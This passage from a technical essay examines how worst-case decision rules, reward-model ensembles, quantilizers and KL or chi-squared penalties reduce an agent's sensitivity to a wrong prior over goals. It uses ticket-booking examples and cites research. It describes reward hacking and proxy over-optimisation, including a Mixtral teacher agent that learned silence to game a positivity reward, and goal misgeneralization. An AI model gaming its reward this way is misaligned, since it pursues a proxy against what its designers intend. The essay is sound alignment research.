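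The ticket program can make the same mistake. Suppose a user who wants a low price sees only the express on the booking page, but the program assumes that all three trains were on offer. Each time the user buys the express, the program assigns a higher probability to the user wanting speed, even though the express is the worst ticket for the user's goal. The paper found that some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so designers who cannot avoid error may be able to choose the safer kind.

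*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning from an expert who pursues a slightly wrong goal. A program watches the expert in several environments and uses the reward it infers in new ones. If a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour everywhere, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The guarantee does not cover experts whose mistakes fit no single nearby reward.

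The same analysis applies when the expert acts more randomly than the program assumes. If the expert's choices respond half as strongly to differences in reward as assumed, the program infers the correct reward function multiplied by one half. This is harmless if the agent maximises that function alone, but if the function is part of a mixture, halving its scale has the same effect as halving its odds.

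## Does choosing for the worst case reduce the sensitivity?

If an agent never uses the probabilities of its candidate utility functions, errors in those probabilities cannot affect its choice. Worst-case rules build on this idea and judge an action by how badly it could turn out. They make the agent less sensitive to the probabilities, but more sensitive to which candidates its designers included and to details that make no difference to an average.

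### Worst-case rules for the ticket program

Suppose again that the semi-fast train is worth only 4 to either kind of user, so at even odds an expected utility maximiser buys one of the other two tickets. A more cautious agent could follow one of these rules instead.

- Under maximin over utility functions, the agent scores each action by its lowest value under any candidate and takes the action with the highest score, max_a min_i u_i(a). Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace the idea to Abraham Wald's work of 1950. They compare it to a game against a malevolent Nature that chooses the worst case after seeing the agent's choice.
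- Under maximin over priors, the agent keeps a set Γ of priors and scores each action by its lowest expected utility under any of them, max_a min_{p∈Γ} Σ_i p_i u_i(a). Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. If Γ contains one prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and if Γ contains every prior, it is maximin over utility functions.
- Under minimax regret, the agent works out how far each action falls short of the best available action under each candidate, and takes the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.
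- Under the penalty form, which Hansen and Sargent (2023) discuss in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, an imaginary opponent may choose any prior p but pays for moving away from a baseline prior p₀. The agent maximises min_p [Σ_i p_i u_i(a) + ξD(p, p₀)], where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors and ξ is the price of each unit of it.

The minimum in the penalty form equals −ξ ln Σ_i p₀_i e^(−u_i(a)/ξ). This is close to expected utility under p₀ when ξ is very large, and it approaches the action's lowest value among the candidates with positive probability as ξ approaches zero.

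| | Slow train | Express | Semi-fast train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the user wants a low price | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Value if the user wants speed | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected utility at even odds | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lowest expected utility if the price column has a probability between 0.35 and 0.65 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Penalty form with ξ = 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4 |

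Under all the cautious rules, the program buys the semi-fast ticket. If even odds are correct, this loses 1 on average. If the program is badly wrong about the odds, the semi-fast ticket can prevent a large loss. For example, a maximiser that gives speed a probability of 0.9 when the correct figure is 0.1 buys the express ticket, which is worth 1 on average. The semi-fast ticket is still worth 4.

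Designers can also give the worst case a weight e and the expected utility a weight 1 − e. The slow train and the express then each score 5(1 − e), so the program switches to the semi-fast train once e exceeds 0.2. This rule is the same as maximin over all priors of the form (1 − e)p₀ + eq, where q can be any prior. At e = 0.2, the probability of the price column can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. In the penalty form, the program switches when ξ falls below about 12.2. Both rules require the designers to choose a number, and near the switching point a small error in that number can change the program's choice.

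A coin toss between the slow train and the express beats the semi-fast train under every rule in the table. Its expected value is 5 in both columns, and its largest expected regret is 5. Hansen and Sargent give a similar example, in which choosing randomly between two acts, with known odds, removes all exposure to the unknown. But the toss protects only the average, since the traveller still gets a ticket worth either 10 or 0. Designers who chose a cautious rule to prevent a ticket worth 0 would have to forbid the toss.

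### Sensitivity to the list of candidates

Suppose somebody adds a third candidate to the program's list, a traveller who would regard taking the semi-fast train as a disaster. For this traveller, the slow train and the express are each worth −1, and the semi-fast train is worth −100. The designers think only one user in a million is like this.

The new candidate changes the expected utility of each ticket by at most about 0.0001. Under maximin, however, the program no longer buys the semi-fast ticket, because that ticket's lowest value is −100, while the lowest value of each of the other two is −1. The program also rejects it under minimax regret, because its largest regret rises to 99. A program that gives weight e to the worst case doesn't buy it for any value of e. Users who want a low price or speed therefore lose their guaranteed 4 because of a candidate that is almost certainly wrong.

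This particular change helps on average, since the other tickets are worth 5. But if the semi-fast train were worth 6 to ordinary users, as it was originally, the same addition would lower the average from 6 to 5. The designers' error is now in listing the third candidate, rather than in the weights. Leaving out a candidate that matters is as dangerous as before, because the agent's guarantee covers only the utility functions on its list.

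The penalty form still accounts for probabilities, so a sufficiently improbable candidate has no effect. With ξ = 10, the program keeps the semi-fast train as long as the third candidate has a probability below about 1 in 1.6 million. But a candidate's influence grows exponentially with the harm it predicts, whereas for an expected utility maximiser it grows only in proportion to the harm. Doubling the harm, so that the semi-fast train was worth −200 to the third traveller, would lower the threshold to about 1 in 36 billion.

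Maximin is also sensitive to the zero point of each utility function. Adding 10 to every value in the price column doesn't change anyone's preferences or an expected utility maximiser's choice. But the tickets' lowest values become 0 for the slow train, 10 for the express and 4 for the semi-fast train, so under maximin the program buys the express.

Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because it uses only differences in value, but it depends on scale and on the other options. Suppose the program can also book an overnight bus worth 30 to a user who wants a low price and −50 to one who wants speed. The largest regrets are then 20 for the slow train, 30 for the express, 26 for the semi-fast train and 60 for the bus. The program doesn't book the bus, but adding the bus makes it buy the slow ticket instead of the semi-fast one. Nehring (2009) defends this kind of behaviour in *Coping Rationally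 with Ambiguity*, arguing that robust choice inherently depends on context and so can legitimately violate the usual conditions for consistent choice.

An agent that chooses for the worst case over a set of priors can lose its guarantee if the true prior is just outside the set. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, give the example of a seller who knows only the median amount that buyers would pay. If the median is 10, the highest average revenue the seller can guarantee is 5, by charging exactly 10. But if every buyer would pay at most 9.99, nobody buys and revenue is zero.

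Charging 9 would have guaranteed average revenue of at least 4.50 per potential buyer for any median down to 9. Ball and Kattwinkel's general remedy is similar. The designer enlarges the set to include every prior within some distance of it, using a measure of distance that treats 9.99 and 10 as close together. The guarantee then also holds approximately just outside the new set. Maselli (2025), in *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, finds that the jump also disappears if the seller considers distributions outside the set but counts them less the further away they are.

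These collapses come from small errors in the buyers' valuations, not in their probabilities. If there are finitely many utility functions and all of them are exactly right, an action's expected utility changes gradually with the prior, and the guarantee does not jump.

### Guarding against small errors

Designers who trust their prior fairly well may want protection only against priors close to it. Choosing the action with the best worst-case average over a set of distributions is known as distributionally robust optimisation. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out what it amounts to when the set is a small neighbourhood of the agent's posterior. For a wide class of distance measures, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

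expected cost + √(2ε) × σ,

where ε is the size of the neighbourhood and σ is the standard deviation of the expected cost across the agent's hypotheses. (This assumes a standard scaling of the distance measure.)

The reason is clearest for a quadratic measure of distance. Suppose the opponent multiplies the probability of hypothesis i by 1 + t_i, and the distance is half the average of t_i² under the agent's posterior.

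1. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of t_i is zero.
2. The distance is at most ε, so the standard deviation of t_i is at most √(2ε).
3. The expected cost rises by the average of t_i times the cost under hypothesis i. Since t_i averages zero, this is the covariance of the two.
4. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the rise is at most √(2ε) × σ.

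The opponent achieves this maximum by changing each hypothesis's probability in proportion to how far the action's cost under that hypothesis is above or below the average, provided that no probability has to fall below zero. If an action has the same cost under every hypothesis, the opponent cannot raise its expected cost.

In the ticket example, the slow train and the express each have a standard deviation of 5, and the semi-fast train has a standard deviation of 0. The program switches to the semi-fast train when 5 − 5√(2ε) falls below 4, which happens once ε exceeds 0.02. The neighbourhood at ε = 0.02 again contains the priors that give the price column a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In the penalty form, Gotoh and colleagues find that the adjustment is proportional to the variance rather than the standard deviation.

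This kind of protection can sacrifice little expected performance when that performance changes little near its best point. In a pricing example from Gotoh and colleagues, a seller expects to sell 5 − 0.5p units at price p but is unsure of both numbers. The best price is 5, with an expected revenue of 12.50. Lowering the price to 4 reduces expected revenue by only 4 percent but, under the uncertainties they assume, reduces the standard deviation of revenue across hypotheses by 36 percent.

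The formula is only an approximation for most distance measures, and it can underestimate the effect of rare disasters. If ε = 0.045 and we include the traveller who has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, the formula gives the slow train a score of 3.50 and the semi-fast train 3.97. These scores are exact for the quadratic measure. But if the designers measure distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the opponent can raise the rare traveller's probability to about 6 in 1,000. The semi-fast train then scores 3.39 and the slow train 3.51, so the program switches to the slow train. Both measures have the same approximate penalty, but the designers' choice between them determines how much weight the agent gives to improbable candidates.

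As the agent learns, σ shrinks, and the penalty disappears once the agent is certain of one hypothesis. This is reasonable if the hypothesis is correct, but it leaves the agent with no protection if it has become certain of the wrong utility function. The opponent can only reweight hypotheses that already have some probability, so it can't add a goal that the designers left out.

Gotoh and colleagues also consider errors in the likelihood, the agent's account of what it will observe if a given hypothesis is true. Learning which hypothesis fits best does not remove the sensitivity to these errors. For example, a seller who knows exactly how average demand depends on price can still be wrong about how sales vary around that average.

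### Can a better prior do the same job?

Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that designers should improve their mixture of utility functions instead of replacing it with a worst-case rule. If they have good reason to think that taking the minimum over utility functions would avoid some problem, they can estimate how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it. They can then include these estimates in the mixture, which also lets the agent weigh the problem against other gains.

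His examples come from his model of valuable, necessary and disastrous variables. Suppose a trillion trillion variables might be necessary, but only one is. An agent that maximises the minimum treats them all as necessary and never lets any fall below zero. If one is already below zero, the agent will give up almost everything of value for a tiny chance of raising it again. An agent that maximises the average would do neither, because it knows how unlikely each variable is to matter.

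The 2026 paper *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* gives this argument some mathematical support. It proves that, when the agent may randomise, a choice is optimal under maximin exactly when it is optimal for some belief that is adversarial to it. (Strictly, the belief is a ranked series of probability distributions.) For the two original columns, that choice is the coin toss, which is one of the best options at even odds. The paper also notes that a maximin choice can be weakly dominated, meaning that another choice is never worse and sometimes better. If the program could buy a ticket worth 4 to one user and 9 to the other, maximin would give it no reason to prefer that ticket to the semi-fast one.

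But changing the weights is not always enough. No prior over the two columns makes the semi-fast train the best choice, because one of the other tickets is always worth at least 5. Designers who want the program to buy it without tossing a coin have to change the utility functions as well. The penalty form does this. Maximising −ξ ln Σ_i p₀_i e^(−u_i(a)/ξ) leads to the same choices as maximising the ordinary average of −e^(−u_i(a)/ξ), because the logarithm preserves order. The cautious agent is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose candidate utility functions all have steeply diminishing returns. In this case Armstrong's claim is exactly right, although the designers still have to choose ξ.

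A commenter replied that the argument may fail when an adversary chooses the unknown. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads, and an opponent places a landmine on one of them. A driver who thinks the mine is probably on the left road always goes right, and an opponent who can predict this puts the mine on the right. If the driver tosses a coin, the chance of meeting the mine is one half wherever the opponent puts it. A better prior doesn't solve the problem, because at even odds a Bayesian driver is indifferent between the roads, so the prior provides no reason to toss the coin instead of going right every time.

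This reply is convincing for real opponents, such as people who tamper with an agent's feedback. It applies less clearly to an honest user's goals, because a traveller's utility function does not change to make the program's choices worse. An agent's own search can act somewhat like an opponent, since it finds the actions that the agent most overrates. But a prior can allow for that, as shrinkage does for noisy scores, if the designers can describe the errors well enough.

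Armstrong concedes that people may outsmart themselves when they try to account for all their preferences, and that a crude minimum could then be safer in practice. He also describes his argument as not fully proven. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether designers can put what they fear into numbers. If they can, averaging uses that knowledge better than a worst-case rule does. Otherwise, a worst-case rule helps only if the feared case is among those it considers.

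### Treating a written reward as evidence

The best-known test of worst-case planning over goals starts from a reward function that a designer has written down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability of a written reward, given the true one, is proportional to

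exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training environment),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass, and doesn't think about lava. Because the training map contains no lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. So the written reward provides no evidence about the right weight on lava, and the robot is as unsure about it as it was at the start.

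If the robot maximises average reward and its prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, it treats lava as neutral and drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from its posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

In one test, the training maps were grids with only dirt and grass around the target, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. A robot that chose for the worst case entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where it saw 50 numerical features of each cell and none of them directly indicated lava. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

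Choosing the worst reward function separately for each step worked much better than choosing one for the whole path. For a whole path, a single sampled function has to assign a low value to every dangerous type of cell, and a small sample may not include such a function.

The choice of zero point mattered too, as it did when the price column gained 10. If the researchers set the value of one action to zero under every reward function, the robot takes that action unless another is better under all of them. They tried several reference points, and the average features from the training map worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path.

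A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. They also say the method cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

Minimax regret may suit training better than maximin when some situations are bad whatever the agent does. If the ticket program's list includes a traveller for whom every ticket is worth −100, all three tickets have the same lowest value, so maximin cannot choose between them. Every ticket has zero regret for that traveller, so minimax regret still selects the semi-fast one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two approaches for agents that might learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.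 It argues that minimising worst-case expected regret is necessary to prevent this under every possible change of environment, and that maximin over expected value leaves agents susceptible to it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can apply worst-case rules by training several reward models and comparing their scores, instead of listing utility functions by hand. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

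Suppose five reward models all give the support program's standard reply a score of 5. Four of them score deleting the account at 8, and the fifth scores it at 1. The mean score for deletion is 6.6, so a program that maximises the mean deletes the account. A program that maximises the lowest score sends the reply, because deletion's lowest score is 1. So does a program that maximises the mean minus a quarter of the variance, which is about 4.6 for deletion. But if all five models make the same mistake and score deletion at 6 or 7, the program deletes the account under all three rules.

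Researchers are still developing both kinds of cautious rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses an ensemble whose members each imply a reward, and the final model is the one that would result from optimising the lowest of these rewards, with a penalty for departing from a reference model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores. Developers can average over this distribution or guard against other distributions close to it, as in Hansen and Sargent's rule.

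One obstacle is computation. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), ensembles need too much of it to be practical when developers use large language models and keep training against the scores. The paper proposes a single reward model that also estimates how uncertain each of its scores is.

A more basic problem is that disagreement between the models may be a poor measure of how wrong they are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), who trained ensembles of language reward models on resampled data. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and using that uncertainty to choose which examples people should label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed the weak relationship partly to the models' similarity, since they had fine-tuned all of them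 from the same language model.

A calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of five models has a normally distributed error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the lowest score is on average 1.16 below the mean score. If 90 percent of the variance is common to all five, the lowest score is on average only 0.37 below the mean, although each model is as inaccurate as before. The mean score's error then has a standard deviation of 0.96, and adding more similar models cannot reduce it below 0.95.

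## Does limiting how hard the agent optimises reduce the sensitivity?

Worst-case rules change how an agent scores its actions, but the agent still takes whichever action scores highest. If it badly overrates that action, nothing limits the damage. A soft optimiser favours high-scoring actions but stays close to a base distribution, a set of action probabilities that its designers trust. The base distribution might describe what competent people do in the same situation.

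### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known soft optimiser, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to maximising. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes the kind of failure she had in mind. A program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks actions by score and samples from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, it picks one of the top 100 at random. At q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

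Suppose that the score equals the true value for 990 of the 1,000 actions, and that these values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other ten actions score 2 but are worth −10.

| Rule | Chance of a flawed action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | −10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | −0.14 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5% | 0.36 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.45 | 2.2% | 0.54 |
| Random choice | 1% | 0.40 |

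At q = 0.1, the top 100 actions are the ten flawed ones and the 90 best sound ones, which average about 0.95. The flawed actions cancel out everything the sound ones contribute. A larger q dilutes the flawed actions, and above about 0.22 the quantilizer does better than random choice.

Taylor's guarantee limits the harm. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, p(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) any non-negative measure of its harm.

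1. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q. So p(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives Σ_a p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a γ(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the scores, so the guarantee holds whatever the agent's prior over utility functions. A wrong prior can change which actions reach the top fraction, but it cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. In the example, if each flawed action has a cost of 10, the expected cost is 0.1 under random choice and 1 at q = 0.1. This reaches the bound because all the flawed actions score highest.

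According to Carey's *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely an action can become.

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is already fairly safe. Suppose true utility runs from 0 to 1, and the loss is the shortfall from 1. If the base distribution averages 0.98, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages at least 0.8, however wrong its prior. If the base distribution averages 0.5, the same quantilizer has no guarantee.

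### Repeated choices

The guarantee weakens when an agent quantilizes many times. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes three particular actions in a row, and the base distribution picks each with probability 0.01. Following the base distribution then causes the disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 can take each action with probability as high as 0.1, so it can cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. Over k choices, the factor of 1/q in the guarantee grows to (1/q)^k.

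If each action adds a cost that doesn't depend on the others, the total cost is at most 1/q times the base total, but it still grows with every choice. In the 1,000-action example, a quantilizer with q = 0.45 has an 89 percent chance of taking at least one flawed action in 100 independent choices, compared with 63 percent for random choice.

Designers can restore the factor of 1/q by quantilizing over whole plans, but the agent then has much less freedom at each step. To keep the overall factor to 10 over 100 separate choices, it would need a q of about 0.98 for each, so it would barely optimise.

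In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen suggests sampling a plan one action at a time, with each action's probabilities depending on the earlier actions, so that the plan follows the quantilized distribution over whole plans. This method doesn't require the costs to be independent. A commenter was unsure it would work, because exact ways of splitting a distribution over plans into steps may be rare.

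### The Kullback–Leibler penalty

A tiny error in the prior can still move an action across a quantilizer's cutoff, which changes its probability from zero to γ(a)/q. A penalty makes the change gradual. The agent chooses a distribution π over actions that maximises

E_π[U] − λ KL(π, γ),

where U is the mixture utility, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the base distribution, and λ is the price of each unit of divergence. Developers of language models commonly use this penalty when they train a model against a learned reward. The best distribution is

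π*(a) = γ(a) e^(U(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which for any π becomes λ ln Z − λ KL(π, π*). A divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by setting π equal to π*.

Suppose a wrong prior shifts the mixture utility of every action by at most δ. The term e^(U(a)/λ) then changes by a factor of at most e^(δ/λ), and so does the normalising constant Z. Each action's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2δ/λ). If the belief is at total variation distance d from the reference belief, and the best and worst actions differ by at most B under each candidate, the relevant shift is at most Bd and the factor is at most e^(2Bd/λ).

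The table illustrates this with the original ticket program, whose semi-fast train is worth 6. The program gives the price column a probability of 0.65, while the reference belief gives it 0.55. The program's base distribution gives each train a probability of one third. The table lists the expected value of the program's choice under the reference belief.

| Rule | Program believes 0.65 | Program believes 0.55 | Loss from the error |
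|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 5.50 | 6.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.5 | 5.63 | 5.82 | 0.19 |
| Penalty with λ = 2 | 5.58 | 5.51 | −0.07 |
| Random choice | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |

With λ = 2, the error no longer causes a loss and even helps slightly, because it moves probability away from the express, the worst ticket under the reference belief. But the program now achieves about 5.5 whether its belief is right or wrong, the same as the maximiser with the wrong belief. Only the milder penalty improves on the maximiser without losing most of the benefit of a correct belief.

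The penalty lowers the agent's expected utility, under its own belief, by at most λ ln(1/γ(a*)), where a* is its highest-scoring action. The loss can't be larger because the agent could put all its probability on a* and incur a penalty of exactly that size. With 1,000 actions equally likely under γ and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.07. Halving λ halves this limit but squares the factor by which an error can change the action probabilities.

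The error also causes a smaller loss on the penalised objective, which is expected utility minus the penalty. This loss equals λ times the divergence between the distribution the agent chose and the one it should have chosen. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is at most δ²/(2λ), while a maximiser can lose 2δ. The penalised bound is lower whenever δ is less than 4λ, and it shrinks with the square of the error, as the loss did under diminishing returns.

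Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, found the same square in a learning problem. Their agent chooses actions over T rounds and learns from noisy rewards between 0 and 1, but no reward function it considers is exactly right. The best of them is wrong by up to ζ. With high probability, the agent's total regret is at most proportional to

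(1/λ) × (a learning term + Tζ²).

The learning term grows slowly for many simple classes of reward function, but the second term grows with every round because no amount of data removes the error. With ζ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 10, up to a constant. When each round has H steps, this part of the bound is multiplied by H³, so ten steps make it a thousand times larger.

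The bound only covers regret on the penalised objective, so it doesn't count the value the agent gives up by staying near the base distribution. The agent also needs to know ζ, or try a range of guesses, and ζ has to cover the error on every possible action. A reward function that is right about almost everything but wrong by 1 about a single rare action has ζ = 1.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare but very large errors can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose each score is the true utility plus an independent error, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. An agent can then raise its average score by making errors above some high threshold slightly more common.

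| Threshold t | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | about 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The average score rises by the same amount in each row, but the penalty almost disappears. The true utility stays at the base average because the errors are independent of it. If the errors were normally distributed with a variance of 1, raising their average by 15 would require a divergence of 112.5.

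Kwa and colleagues proved that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policy achieves an average score as high as you like at any divergence above zero. If true utility has a light tail, its average cannot rise much when the divergence is small, so nearly all the gain in score is error. The exponential formula also fails under heavy tails because Z is infinite.

The penalty does work when the error is independent of true utility and both have sufficiently light tails. The weight e^(U/λ) is then the product of one factor for the true utility and one for the error, so the true utility has the same distribution as it would if the scores contained no error.

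To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models for language, and 16,000 chat model responses with one of them. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

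This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence caused the over-optimisation in earlier experiments.

Designers can rule out heavy tails by setting upper and lower limits on the reward. But a limit can misrepresent the goal, as the cap on losses did in the catastrophe example. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose capped reward would give it no reason to care about the largest gains and losses.

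### The chi-squared penalty

The last column of the table suggests another solution. The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the base distribution, of the squared difference between π(a)/γ(a) and 1. It grows much faster than the Kullback–Leibler divergence when an agent makes a rare action common. For a quantilizer, it equals 1/q − 1 if the top fraction ends exactly between two actions.

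Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used it to bound the true reward from below. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the actions that the base policy takes. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. For any policy that never does anything the base policy would never do,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

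The proof takes three steps.

1. Write the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy.
2. Moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The rest of the gain in the proxy is r times the gain in true reward. Dividing by r gives the result.

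An agent that optimises harder needs a more accurate belief to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 raises the average score by 0.87 standard deviations and is certain to improve the true reward if r is above 0.5. With q = 0.1, the average score rises by 1.56 standard deviations, but the guarantee requires r to be above about 0.85.

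The condition on r rules out some proxies that look good. In the 1,000-action example, 99 percent of the scores are exactly right, but the ten flawed actions make the correlation about −0.21, so the theorem does not apply. Every value of λ in the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives a lower average than random choice, because the exponential weights depend on how far a flawed action's score exceeds the others. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, which is why the one with q = 0.45 does better than random choice.

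Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on problems where optimising a proxy had gone badly. In one, an agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients using a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. They applied each penalty either to the agent's actions in each state or to the combinations of states and actions it visits. The second version matters because slightly too little insulin each time can add up to a dangerous glucose level. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

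| Training method | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |

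Every penalty prevented the worst results. Penalising the visited states usually helped more than replacing one divergence with the other. In a language model experiment, where the two versions are equivalent, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the Kullback–Leibler penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. Designers who don't know it would have to estimate the correlation r. The strength given by the theorem is proportional to √(1 − r²), so overestimating r makes the penalty too weak.

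### When the base distribution is wrong

All these guarantees compare the agent with its base distribution, which is often a model trained to imitate people. An agent can stay close to the imitation and still do things those people never would. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitation takes it one time in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

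*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that careful Bayesian imitation makes this problem hard to avoid. The paper's imitator assigns a prior probability to every computable model of how people behave, with higher probabilities for shorter programs. For each model M, it therefore also includes a model M′ that behaves like M until some event that has never happened, such as the start of 2030, and then maximises the agent's reward.

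Suppose M′ takes 20 more bits to write than M, so its prior probability is about a millionth of M's. The data cannot change this ratio before the event, because both models predict the same behaviour until then. After the event, the imitator gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million, even if the people it imitates would never act that way. The agent can therefore adopt this behaviour permanently at a total divergence of about 14, since ln(2²⁰) ≈ 13.9.

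More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A wrong prior over how people behave can therefore remove the protection that limiting optimisation gives against a wrong prior over what they want.

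No practical system does this kind of ideal Bayesian reasoning, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but its total divergence from Mixtral over each conversation could not exceed a set limit.

With a divergence limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the agent's divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent. Another language model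 compared transcripts and rated the original model above the limit-20 agent 89 percent of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that is rare in people, but it does not show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the agent diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator holds for the person too. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

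This again requires realisability, and which models count as "plausible" depends on the prior. To be 99 percent sure of including the true model, designers must set the plausibility threshold below one hundredth of that model's prior probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system can achieve.

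### Is soft optimisation wasteful?

Soft optimisation can only make an agent with the ideal belief do worse. If the agent in the 1,000-action example knew which actions were flawed, it would get 1 by maximising and about 0.77 as a quantilizer with q = 0.45. But if its belief were wrong, maximising could get −10, so designers should let it maximise only if they are more than 98 percent sure that the belief is correct. If the flawed actions were worth −1 instead, the threshold would be 88 percent.

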